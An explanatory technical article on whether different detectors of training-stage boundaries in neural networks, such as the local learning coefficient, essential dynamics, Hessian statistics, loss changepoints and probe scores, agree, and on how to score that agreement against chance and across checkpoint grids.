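# Do different detectors of training stages agree on when the stages begin and end?

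## What is a training stage boundary, and how does each detector find one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the wanted ones), and shifts every weight slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. A small language model may go through fifty thousand steps. The people who train it usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. Researchers can later use the checkpoints to examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or 20,000.

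Researchers who go back in this way often find that the network learned unevenly. In grokking, a well-known case, a network learns, say, addition modulo a prime number from one part of the addition table. It soon answers every training example correctly, but its answers on the rest of the table stay near chance. Test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Another case occurs in transformers, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). It contains attention heads, components that at each token assign weights to the earlier tokens and carry information over from them. Some of these become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" once, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the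 next "Professor". A transformer starts training without induction heads and can acquire them over a fairly short stretch of training.

A stage is a stretch of training during which the network changes in one characteristic way, and a stage boundary is the training step at which one stage ends and the next begins. Boundaries can't be observed directly, so a detector infers them from a signal, which is a number computed at every checkpoint and plotted against the training step. A detector also includes a dating rule, which determines which point on that curve counts as a boundary, such as a peak, a flat spot, or the first crossing of a fixed level. Applying a different rule to the same signal makes a different detector, which gives different dates.

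The discussion below covers five kinds of signal: the local learning coefficient (LLC), essential dynamics, Hessian statistics, changepoints in the loss, and probe scores. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies both the LLC and essential dynamics to small transformers. Its revised version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), includes a comparison with Hessian statistics.

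### The local learning coefficient

The loss can be pictured as a height above a space with one dimension for each weight. At a low point w₀ of this landscape, some small changes to the weights raise the loss and others leave it unchanged. The more changes leave it unchanged, the more degenerate the landscape is at w₀. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this degeneracy. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings can produce the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the local version of the coefficient and a practical way to estimate it.

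The definition runs through volume. Take a small ball around w₀ and collect every weight setting in it whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by no more than ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of that set. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number (the local multiplicity, equal to 1 in the examples below) and λ is the LLC. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the set is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, and making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ the LLC is 1/2 and the same cut in ε shrinks the area only tenfold. For w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/4, and the area shrinks about threefold. A low LLC thus goes with a landscape in which a lot of room remains close to the bottom.

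In simple cases, the LLC is the sum of a contribution from each weight. A weight contributes 1/2 if the loss depends on it quadratically, 1/4 if the dependence is quartic, and nothing if the network does not use it. Steepness does not affect the LLC, so 100w₁² + 100w₂² has the same LLC as w₁² + w₂². Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introductory post on the method, treats it as an effective dimension. Unlike curvature, the LLC also stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates on the weights, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

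Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space of three million dimensions. The estimator instead lets a sampler wander near the checkpoint and records how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂(w₀) = nβ · (average loss under localized sampling − loss at w₀)

Here n is the number of data samples and β is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler is weighted toward low loss. The sampler visits a weight setting w with probability proportional to exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²). If the volume grows as ε^λ, the amount of weight space at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Ignoring the γ term, the sampler visits that excess loss in proportion to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε). The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ recovers λ.

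In practice the sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with random noise and a pull back towards the starting weights added at every step. For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, with batches of 100 text sequences. They set nβ to 100/log 100, or about 21.7, so an average rise in loss of half a unit gives an estimate of about 10.9. Computing the whole curve took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) still uses this formula, but with a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight.

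The term with γ, the localization strength, pulls the sampler back towards the checkpoint w₀. If γ is too small, the sampler can drift to a better solution nearby, and the estimate then describes the wrong place. If γ is too large, the sampler hardly leaves w₀, and its average loss depends more on γ than on the landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as sampling a region large enough to cover the volume of the minimum but too small to include its neighbours. Hoogland and colleagues advise making γ as small as possible without letting the chains escape, and checking the setting on early checkpoints as well as the last one, since a value that works at the end of training can fail earlier.

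All of this theory assumes that w₀ is a local minimum of the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of training typically isn't one, because the loss is still falling, and this can produce a negative estimate. The average rise in loss cannot be negative around a true minimum, so a negative estimate means that the sampler spent much of its time at settings with lower loss than the checkpoint, as *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different volume measure, partly to study networks far from any minimum without what it calls an ad hoc localizing term.

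Hoogland and colleagues concede that their use of the estimator "goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations". They report stable estimates throughout training when the localization is strong enough, and suggest that the estimator may be returning the LLC of some other function for which the current weights are at a critical point. This conjecture is unproven, so an LLC curve over training is best treated as an empirical signal that is supported by a theorem only at minima.

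Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve. They smooth the curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. Where the LLC rises, slows down and rises again, the slope may never reach zero. In that case, they accept the point of least slope as a boundary if the slope there is below a chosen tolerance. A stage is then a rise or a fall in the LLC between one plateau and the next.

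The reason for choosing plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. As data accumulate, the probability distribution over weights concentrates in the region with the lowest value of n · loss + λ · log n, ignoring smaller terms, where n is the number of samples and λ is the LLC. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another and an LLC 5 higher. The distribution is concentrated in the simpler region until about 4,170 samples, then shifts to the more accurate and more complex one. The LLC stays constant between such shifts, so a plateau would mark a period when the network has settled. However, gradient training is not Bayesian updating, and the general connection between the two remains an open question. The evidence that LLC plateaus mean anything in transformers is therefore observational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it largely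 retrospective because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events after training, and nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition beforehand.

### Essential dynamics

Essential dynamics analyzes a model's outputs rather than its weights. It runs every checkpoint on the same set of inputs and joins each checkpoint's outputs into one long column of numbers. The columns form a matrix, and principal component analysis finds the few directions along which they vary most. Hoogland and colleagues keep the top three, so each checkpoint becomes a point in three-dimensional space and the training run, after smoothing, becomes a curve through that space. The name comes from molecular dynamics, where researchers analyze the motion of proteins in the same way.

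The dates come from cusps and vertices in the flat projections of this curve, one for each pair of its first three components. A cusp is a point where the projected curve's velocity and acceleration both vanish, and where the curve may turn sharply. A vertex is a point where the curve briefly moves as if orbiting a fixed centre, meaning that the first, second and third derivatives of its squared distance from that centre are zero. For example, the parabola (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at t = 0, because its squared distance from the point (0, 1/2) is 1/4 + t⁴, which hardly changes near t = 0. A cusp is the limiting case of a vertex in which the centre lies on the curve.

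A form is a time when every projection shows a cusp or a vertex and the centres are all projections of a single point in the three-dimensional space. This detector reports that time. The point is itself a possible set of network outputs, and Hoogland and colleagues offer a toy model of what it might be. In the model, the network can quickly learn a crude heuristic for some inputs. The network's outputs approach the heuristic, stay at a nearly constant distance from it once there is no more to gain, and then move on, while the loss keeps falling because of slower learning elsewhere.

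The detector requires a feature to appear in all the projections because principal component analysis can produce curves that look meaningful even when the data is random. The component scores of a high-dimensional random walk oscillate like sine waves, and plotting one against another gives loops with turning points. Hoogland and colleagues treat such loops as their null hypothesis and do not interpret a feature that appears in only one projection.

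The definition also allows a numerical check, since at the time of a form each component score must either be at a turning point or equal the form's corresponding coordinate. In the language model, one score was 109 against a coordinate of 99, and another was 33 against 33. In the regression model, a score was 64 against a coordinate of 61. These are reasonable matches, though no margin for failure is given. Finding vertices also takes more judgement than finding plateaus. One method is to plot the best-fitting circle at each point of the curve and look for places where many neighbouring circles nearly coincide. Another is to trace the path of the circles' centres and look for its cusps.

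### Hessian statistics

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. It describes how the loss landscape curves around a checkpoint. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in one direction, and the largest is the curvature in the direction that curves most. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. For the loss aw₁² + bw₂², the eigenvalues are 2a and 2b, and the trace is 2a + 2b. The Hessian of a network with 50,000 weights has 2.5 billion entries, but software can estimate the largest eigenvalue and the trace without writing it out.

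Curvature and degeneracy are different properties. Doubling a and b doubles the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace but leaves the LLC at 1. The Hessians of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero at the origin, but the first function's LLC is twice the second's. In a real network, the largest eigenvalue and the trace depend mostly on a few high-curvature directions, which are the least degenerate. The two kinds of signal should therefore place some boundaries at different times even without noise.

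It is harder to define a rule for dating stage boundaries from Hessian curves. The natural choice is a turning point, where curvature switches between rising and falling. Hoogland and colleagues describe such turns in their curves and compare them with the LLC boundaries, but they give no formal criterion for which turns count, so anyone who repeats the comparison has to supply one.

### Changepoints in the loss

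The loss is the cheapest signal, since every training run records it anyway. A changepoint is a time at which a statistical procedure judges that the behaviour of a series has changed, and penalised detection is a standard way of making that judgement. The procedure cuts the series into segments, fits a simple model to each, and picks the cuts that minimise

total misfit of the segments + penalty × number of cuts

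Without the penalty, the procedure would cut at every checkpoint, because a segment with only one value fits perfectly. For example, if the loss values are 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, a single segment has mean 4 and a squared misfit of 6. A cut after the third value reduces the misfit to zero but adds one penalty, so the procedure reports a changepoint only if the penalty is below 6. The number of stages it finds and the smallest event it can detect both depend on this setting.

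The choice of simple model matters as much as the penalty. Fitting a constant to each segment divides a steadily declining loss into several stages, even if nothing in particular changed during the decline. Fitting a straight line to each segment puts the boundaries where the slope changes. Both methods are called changepoint detection, but they can put the boundaries at quite different points on the same loss curve.

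### Probe scores

Unlike the signals described so far, a probe score requires some idea of what the network is learning, because it measures one named structure or skill. The score can be based on a head's attention pattern, on the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activations, or on a progress measure that a researcher has derived from knowing how the finished network solves its task. The boundary is usually the first checkpoint where the score passes a fixed threshold.

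One example is the prefix-matching score for induction heads, which comes from earlier work by Olsson and colleagues. To compute it, Hoogland and colleagues generate 10,000 sequences of 128 random tokens. Each sequence contains a token A followed by a token B in its first half, and A again in its second half. The other tokens are random, so only the earlier pair helps predict what comes after the second A. An induction head should attend from the second A to the B that followed the first. The score is a head's average attention to that B, and the point in training where the score crosses a threshold, such as 0.5, gives the date of the boundary.

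The first version of the paper describes the score as attention to B, but the revised version describes it as attention to the first A. Only attention to B fits what an induction head does. A head that just attends to earlier copies of the current token would score low under the first description and high under the second, and the two scores could cross their thresholds thousands of steps apart.

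Grokking shows how much the date of a transition can depend on the choice of probe. Training accuracy and test accuracy are both probe scores in this broad sense. With a threshold of 95 per cent for each, training accuracy gives a date early in the run and test accuracy gives one much later. Both dates are correct for what they measure. A probe can only date the transition it was built for, so it cannot detect one that no one has thought of. The LLC and essential dynamics are appealing because they might reveal such transitions.

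### One transition, several dates

Suppose that a network acquires a single skill, and that a noise-free signal follows the acquisition along an S-shaped curve

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 10,000)/1,000))

where t is the training step. The signal sits near 0 at the beginning, climbs through 0.5 at step 10,000 and levels off near 1. The example is invented, and its only purpose is to remove every source of disagreement except the dating rule.

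| Dating rule | Date (training step) |
|---|---|
| Onset: s first exceeds 0.1 | 7,803 |
| Steepest point (s also passes 0.5 here) | 10,000 |
| High threshold: s first exceeds 0.9 | 12,197 |
| Following plateau: slope has dropped to 5% of its peak | 14,357 |

Onset and plateau are 6,554 steps apart, even for one transition in one signal with no measurement error. A changepoint procedure that fits one constant on each side of a single cut, over the first 20,000 steps, would place the boundary at step 10,000. If it fitted straight lines and allowed two cuts, it would place one before that step and one after. Two researchers could therefore report that one detector finds a transition much earlier than another when only their rules for placing the boundary differ. Subtracting a fixed correction does not help much, because the gap grows with the width of the transition. If the climb takes twice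 as long, onset and plateau are about 13,100 steps apart.

The plateau rule for the LLC places a boundary where the slope is smallest between two changes, so the boundary's position depends on the later change as well as the earlier one. If the invented curve had a second, identical climb centred on step 30,000, the slope per step would be smallest at step 20,000, halfway between the two climbs. If the second climb were centred on step 50,000 instead, the boundary would move to step 30,000, even though the first skill developed exactly as before. A threshold on a probe for the first skill would not move. Anyone comparing the plateau rule with a probe threshold therefore has to decide beforehand whether a plateau boundary should match the end of the earlier change or the start of the later one, because in a run with long pauses it can be close to one and far from the other.

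## How is the match between two sets of boundaries scored?

Two detectors run on the same checkpoints can produce lists of boundaries that differ in length, and usually nobody knows which list is right. Anyone scoring the match has to decide how close two boundaries must be to count as the same one, and what to do with boundaries that have no match in the other list. They also need to know what score two unrelated lists would get.

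The worked example is the regression transformer from Hoogland and colleagues, which has about 50,000 weights, trains for 500,000 steps, and learns to fit linear functions to examples in its input. The LLC curve gives four boundaries inside the run, and essential dynamics gives four forms. Hoogland and colleagues publish the dates but don't score the match, so the gaps in the table and all the scores for their models below are new calculations.

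| LLC boundary (step) | Form (step) | Gap in steps | Gap in decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 34,500 | 5,500 | 0.06 |
| 126,000 | 106,100 | 19,900 | 0.07 |
| 320,000 | 168,900 | 151,100 | 0.28 |

A decade is a factor of ten in the training step. If two boundaries are 0.3 decades apart, the later step is about twice the earlier one, and if they are 0.1 decades apart, the later step is about 26 per cent larger.

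### Matching within a tolerance window

A tolerance window is the largest gap at which two dates still count as the same boundary. One-to-one matching pairs dates from the two lists that lie within the window of each other, and uses each date at most once. The standard scores then follow, as in the benchmark by van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*. One list acts as the reference. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of dates from the detector under test, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of reference dates. F1 is their harmonic mean:

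F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (number of dates in both lists together)

Switching which list is the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. This is convenient here because there is no good reason to treat either the LLC or essential dynamics as the reference.

With a window of 25,000 steps, three of the four regression pairs match, and the pair at 320,000 and 168,900 does not. With a window of 0.3 decades, three pairs also match, but the pair at 1,000 and 2,500 is the one that does not. Both windows give an F1 of 0.75, so the score alone does not show that they match different sets of pairs. With a window of 0.1 decades, only the two middle pairs match, and the F1 is 0.5.

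The two lists can differ in length, as they do for Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Its LLC boundaries are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and its forms from essential dynamics are at steps 7,000 and 17,700. With the LLC as the reference and a window of 0.1 decades, both forms match an LLC boundary, so precision is 2/2. The other two LLC boundaries have no match, so recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. The score would be the same whether essential dynamics missed two real transitions or two of the LLC boundaries were false.

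The one-to-one rule matters in this example because the form at 7,000 is within 0.1 decades of both 6,500 and 8,500. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, count every reference date that has a detected date within the window, even if another reference date has already been matched to it. By that rule the two forms account for three LLC boundaries. Precision becomes 3/2, recall 3/4 and F1 1, even though no form is near step 900. Truong and colleagues state that precision stays between 0 and 1 if the window is smaller than the shortest spacing between reference dates. That condition is too weak, because the shortest spacing here is 0.117 decades and precision still exceeds 1 with a window of 0.1. To prevent this, the window would have to be less than half the shortest spacing, or the matching would have to be one-to-one.

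Current work mostly does the latter. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) uses a margin with a rule against double counting. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026) looks for where a text switches between human and machine authorship, and matches boundaries one-to-one within a margin of a single observation.

Precision is undefined for a detector that reports no boundaries, so empty lists need a convention. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* gives an F1 of 1 when both lists are empty and 0 when only one is. Van den Burg and Williams instead add the start of the series to both lists as a trivial boundary. This guarantees one match, which would raise the language model's F1 from 0.67 to 0.75 and give 0.33 to a detector that found nothing. In their benchmark, a baseline that always reports "no change" averaged 0.645 on single-variable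 series. Only four of the thirteen other algorithms did better at their default settings, and none of the four improvements was statistically significant. Van den Burg and Williams attribute this partly to the small number of changepoints in each series, and they also suspect that many algorithms report a lot of false ones.

The width of the window can affect the score more than the quality of the detector does. *Hunter* (2023), which describes a changepoint detector for software performance data, reports an F1 of 0.148 with a margin of one second and 0.612 with a margin of four. Two competing algorithms scored zero until the margin reached three seconds. A researcher who picks the window after seeing the dates can therefore change the score substantially. Fixing the window beforehand and reporting the score at several widths is safer.

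A window can be asymmetric. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes as data arrive, allows one margin before the true changepoint and a different one after it. This would suit a comparison in which one rule dates the middle of a change and the other dates the plateau that follows, because a lag is then expected. In the regression example, a one-sided window would still leave at least one pair unmatched, because the form at 2,500 comes after its LLC boundary and the other three forms come before theirs.

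### Scores that use segments, gaps or counts

F1 counts a pair of boundaries just inside the window as a full match and a pair just outside it as a complete miss. Several other scores avoid this all-or-nothing rule, but each has its own problems.

The covering metric, which van den Burg and Williams report alongside F1, compares the stages rather than the boundaries. For each stage A in the reference, it finds the stage A′ from the other detector that overlaps A best, where overlap means the length the two have in common divided by the length they span together. It then averages these overlaps, weighting each stage by its length:

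C = (1/T) × sum over A of |A| × max over A′ of ( |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′| )

The covering score averages each stage's best overlap with a stage in the other set, weighted by the stage's length. For the regression model, the LLC stage from step 40,000 to 126,000 overlaps best with the essential-dynamics stage from 34,500 to 106,100. They share 66,100 steps and together span 91,500, so their overlap is 0.72. The whole run scores 0.54. This method needs no tolerance window, but long stages dominate the score. The first LLC stage lasts 1,000 of the run's 500,000 steps, so missing it completely would lower the score by at most 0.2 per cent of the maximum. Measuring lengths on a logarithmic axis from step 100 raises the score to 0.68, because the early stages then take up more of the run and the poorly matched late ones take up less.

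The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any date in either list and the nearest date in the other. For the regression model it is 151,100 steps, because of the boundary at 320,000, or 0.40 decades in log time, because of the boundary at 1,000. For the language model, the distances in steps and in log time both depend on the LLC boundary at 900, which has no counterpart, so a missing boundary is scored as a very badly timed one. Van den Burg and Williams leave the Hausdorff distance out of their benchmark because they say a maximum can obscure how a method with many false positives performs.

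Averaging the gaps instead of taking the largest makes the score less sensitive to one bad date, but it brings back the double-counting problem. The table pairs the form at 168,900 with the LLC boundary at 320,000, but the boundary at 126,000 is much closer. The average gap is 17,450 steps if each form is matched to its nearest LLC boundary, and 44,500 if the table's pairs are kept. The nearest-date average also ignores missed boundaries, so it is only 600 steps for the language model's two forms. *Interactive Change Point Detection using optimisation approach and Bayesian statistics* (2021) has an example in which such an average and F1 rank two methods in opposite orders. One method has an average gap of 67.9 seconds and an F1 of 59.3 per cent, and the other has 284.3 seconds and 68.8 per cent.

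Researchers who divide texts into topics face the same problem, since two readers often agree that the topic changes but mark the change a sentence apart. Their usual score, WindowDiff, slides a frame along the text and records the share of positions at which the two segmentations have different numbers of boundaries inside the frame, so zero is the best score. The frame is usually half as long as the average reference segment, which for the regression model is 50,000 steps. A near miss raises the score a little, because the frame contains one boundary without the other at only a few positions, and a complete miss raises it more.

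WindowDiff has a serious weakness when boundaries are rare. The comparison below shows this with WindowDiff scores for essential dynamics and for an empty list, each measured against the LLC in the regression run. All values use ordinary training steps.

| Score | Essential dynamics | Empty list |
|---|---|---|
| F1, window of 25,000 steps (1 is best) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Covering (1 is best) | 0.54 | 0.32 |
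| WindowDiff (0 is best) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Hausdorff distance (0 is best) | 151,100 steps | undefined |

By WindowDiff, essential dynamics scores barely better than an empty list of boundaries. It puts the boundary at 168,900, so far from 320,000 that WindowDiff counts both a false alarm and a miss, while an empty list has only the miss. The two scores are also close in log time (0.37 and 0.39), so the choice of axis doesn't explain the result.

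Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, list further objections to WindowDiff: the result depends heavily on the frame size, errors near the ends of the text count for less, and one segmentation must be treated as the true one. Their alternative, segmentation similarity (S), counts the edits needed to turn one set of boundaries into the other. Shifting a boundary slightly, adding one, or deleting one each counts as one edit, so a near miss is penalized half as much as a miss paired with a false alarm. S is the share of possible boundary positions that need no edit, which is nearly always high when there are many checkpoints. If a run has 1,000 possible positions and two detectors each report four boundaries, with none of one detector's boundaries close to any of the other's, S is still 0.992.

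*Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance* (Fournier, 2013) finds that WindowDiff and S both favour segmentations with few or tightly clustered boundaries, and proposes boundary similarity (B) instead. B also gives partial credit for near misses, but it divides the total edit penalty by the number of matched pairs and unpaired dates, so empty stretches of the run don't inflate the score. A simplified version gives an unpaired date a penalty of 1 and a near miss a penalty equal to its gap as a fraction of the tolerance window. With a window of 0.3 decades, the regression model scores 0.32 and the language model 0.46. F1 with the same window reverses the ranking, at 0.75 and 0.67, because the regression model has more pairs, but one of them barely fits inside the window.

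For stage boundaries, one-to-one F1 is probably the best main score, provided that the individual gaps appear beside it. It is easy to check by hand and gives an empty list a score of zero. B is also worth reporting where the exact timing matters. None of these scores can show whether a match is better than chance.

### How often would random dates match?

A date chosen without reference to the network, uniformly at random on a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 500,000, has about a 54 per cent chance of "matching" one of the four LLC boundaries, meaning that it falls within 0.3 decades of one. The windows around the boundaries at steps 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 overlap and together cover everything from about step 20,000 to the end of training.

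Four such random dates, matched one-to-one, pair with at least three LLC boundaries about 20 per cent of the time, and their average F1 is 0.46. The observed F1 of 0.75 is above that average, but random dates reach it often enough that it is weak evidence that the detectors agree. The evidence is only slightly stronger with a window of 0.1 decades. The windows then cover 22 per cent of the axis, and random dates produce at least the two observed matches about 16 per cent of the time.

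Agreement coefficients build such a baseline into the score. Fournier and Inkpen use the general form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With F1 as the measure of agreement, the regression model's 0.75 shrinks to 0.54.

These figures depend on how the random dates are drawn. If the axis started at step 1 instead of step 100, the windows of 0.3 decades would cover 35 per cent of it rather than 54. The choice between ordinary and logarithmic time matters even more. Windows of 25,000 steps cover 33 per cent of the run when the random dates are uniform in ordinary steps, and four random dates then match three boundaries only 4 or 5 per cent of the time, which makes such a match look almost convincing. But the same windows cover 83 per cent of the logarithmic axis. If transitions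 tend to cluster early in training, random dates spread evenly over the steps are too weak a baseline.

The window in van den Burg and Williams's benchmark extends five points on either side of a boundary, which covers 3.4 per cent of a series of average length (about 328 points). They also tested whether agreement between their human annotators could be luck. For each series they simulated 100,000 sets of annotations, drawing the number of changepoints from a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 2.3 and placing them uniformly. They counted how often the simulated annotators agreed at least as well as the real ones. Under F1, human agreement beat chance at the 5 per cent level in all but one of 42 series, and the exception has only 15 observations. Under the covering metric, 11 series failed the same test, so even with a strict window, whether agreement on a series beats chance can depend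 on the score.

Independent random dates are a crude baseline because they ignore the characteristic spacing of a real detector's dates. For example, an LLC curve can't have two plateaus at adjacent checkpoints if the smoothing is wide. A circular-shift test keeps the spacing. It leaves one list unchanged and moves every date in the other by the same random amount, wrapping dates that pass the end of the run around to the beginning. The researcher scores many such shifts and reports how often the shifted list matches at least as well as the original. In the regression example, with log time and a window of 0.3 decades, this happens in about 19 per cent of shifts, nearly the same as for independent dates.

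A circular shift artificially joins the end of training to its beginning. If models always change much more early in training than late, two detectors could score higher than the shifted lists merely because both report more boundaries early on.

A permutation test avoids this problem if there are several runs. It pairs the LLC dates from one run with the forms from another, scores every such reshuffled pairing, and compares those scores with the score for pairings from the same run. If the reshuffled pairings score just as well, the detectors may agree only because models of this kind typically change at similar times, and not because they respond to what happened in a particular run. With five runs there are 120 ways to assign one set of lists to the other, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. With three runs there are only six, so no result could reach the conventional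 5 per cent level.

### Association and agreement across runs

With several runs, we can also follow a single transition and examine how its two dates, one from each detector, vary together. The dates are associated if both detectors are late in the same runs. Association is easy to confuse with agreement, which requires the two detectors to give the same dates.

Suppose that one detector dates a transition at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 in three runs, and another dates it at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. The correlation is exactly 1, although the detectors never give the same date. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) penalises the offset:

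CCC = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each detector's dates. With dates measured in thousands of steps, both population variances are 2/3 and the means differ by 1, so the CCC is (4/3)/(7/3), or 0.57. Sample variances would give 0.67. The CCC reaches 1 only if the two dates coincide in every run.

Neither coefficient is useful for comparing the successive boundaries of a single run. Both lists are in chronological order, so pairing them in order always gives a rank correlation of 1. For the four regression pairs in log time, the ordinary correlation is 0.998 and even the CCC is 0.96, though one pair is 151,100 steps apart. The dates span more than a factor of 100, which keeps both values high despite the gaps within pairs. The comparison has to follow one boundary at a time across runs.

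Song and Ye (2026) use both kinds of measure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, where they try to predict the smallest transformer that groks on modular division. They are predicting a number of weights rather than a training step, but the statistical problem is the same. For each model size, they measure a memorisation time, the number of epochs (passes through the training data) a network needs to fit random labels, and a generalisation time, the number it needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen division problems. Generalisation time is shorter in small models, but memorisation time falls more steeply as models grow and eventually becomes the shorter of the two. They predict that grokking begins at the size where the two times are equal. The observed onset is the smallest size at which all ten training runs show a delay between learning the training examples and generalising.

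Across ten primes, predicted and observed onset had a rank correlation of 0.988, so the prediction ordered the primes almost perfectly. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which also penalises consistent over- or underprediction, was only 0.699, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.468 to 0.763. Song and Ye computed the CCC on the logarithms of the model sizes, where a constant ratio becomes a constant offset. The predicted sizes were consistently too high, with the typical observed onset about 32 per cent below the prediction.

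The gap between association and agreement widened when Song and Ye varied the training settings. With different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the rank correlation was 0.806 and the CCC was 0.123. With different learning rates, the correlation was 1.000 and the CCC was 0.619. A correction fitted at one setting would therefore not carry over to another. Once the prime and the weight decay were known, adding the predicted onset did not improve the fit to the observed onset. The association in those experiments may exist only because both onsets depend on the settings, and two detectors could correlate across runs for the same reason.

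Those figures also leave out the cases in which one of the two quantities could not be determined. The weight-decay result uses 19 of 42 combinations of prime and setting, and the learning-rate result uses 6 of 25. Unlike F1, a correlation does not penalize missing pairs, so a study of detectors should report how many boundaries were matched alongside any correlation between the dates of the matched boundaries.

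Changing a dating rule can move the dates a long way while barely changing the rank correlation. In their main analysis, Song and Ye use a threshold of 99 per cent accuracy for most dates but 98 per cent validation accuracy for the end of the grokking delay. When they set every threshold to 99 per cent, one prime dropped out and the typical onset went from 32 to 51 per cent below the prediction, but the rank correlation only fell from 0.988 to 0.967.

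Song and Ye point out that the prediction and the outcome aren't fully independent. The generalisation time is based on when a network's validation accuracy reaches 99 per cent, and the grokking delay on when the same accuracy curve reaches 98 per cent, so part of the correlation comes from the shared curve. Song and Ye shuffle the onsets among the primes to obtain a p-value, but this can't remove that part of the correlation, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shared measurements. The same would be true of two detectors that take their dates from the same loss curve.

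## How do checkpoint spacing and the choice of time axis limit the comparison?

The scores above treat every boundary as an exact training step. But detectors can use only saved checkpoints, so a threshold date only places the crossing between two consecutive checkpoints. If a probe score is below its threshold at step 512 and above it at the next checkpoint, step 1,000, it crossed somewhere between the two. If a second signal crosses its threshold in the same interval, we can't tell from the dates which signal changed first.

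Hoogland and colleagues name four choices that affect where their boundaries fall: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether they take the slope against the step t or log t, and the tolerance for accepting a near-plateau. The procedure needs no further human judgement once these are fixed, but different choices can produce different boundaries for the same training run.

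### The checkpoint grid

Many studies of training use Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, because its checkpoints are public. Each model has 154 of them. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) lists the steps: 0, then the powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A change between steps 512 and 1,000 is therefore located only to within a factor of about two, and so is a change between 1,000 and 2,000. From step 101,000 onwards the gap between checkpoints is less than 1 per cent of the step. The coarse part matters more for many purposes, because induction heads in models of this kind form within roughly the first 2 per cent of training, according to Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*

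Other grids space their checkpoints differently. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* also uses Stanford's Mistral models (unrelated to the French company), which have 609 checkpoints, including one every 100 steps between 2,000 and 20,000. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) widens the gap between checkpoints as training proceeds, to 100 + 0.0249t steps at step t, so 222 checkpoints cover a million steps. The table gives the gap after a given step as a percentage of that step.

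| Grid | Step 2,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Stanford Mistral | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Growing gaps | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Every 100 steps | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

Pythia is still one of the better public choices for studying early training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) needed checkpoints around step 1,000 and rejected several alternatives. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 in its first training stage, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps.

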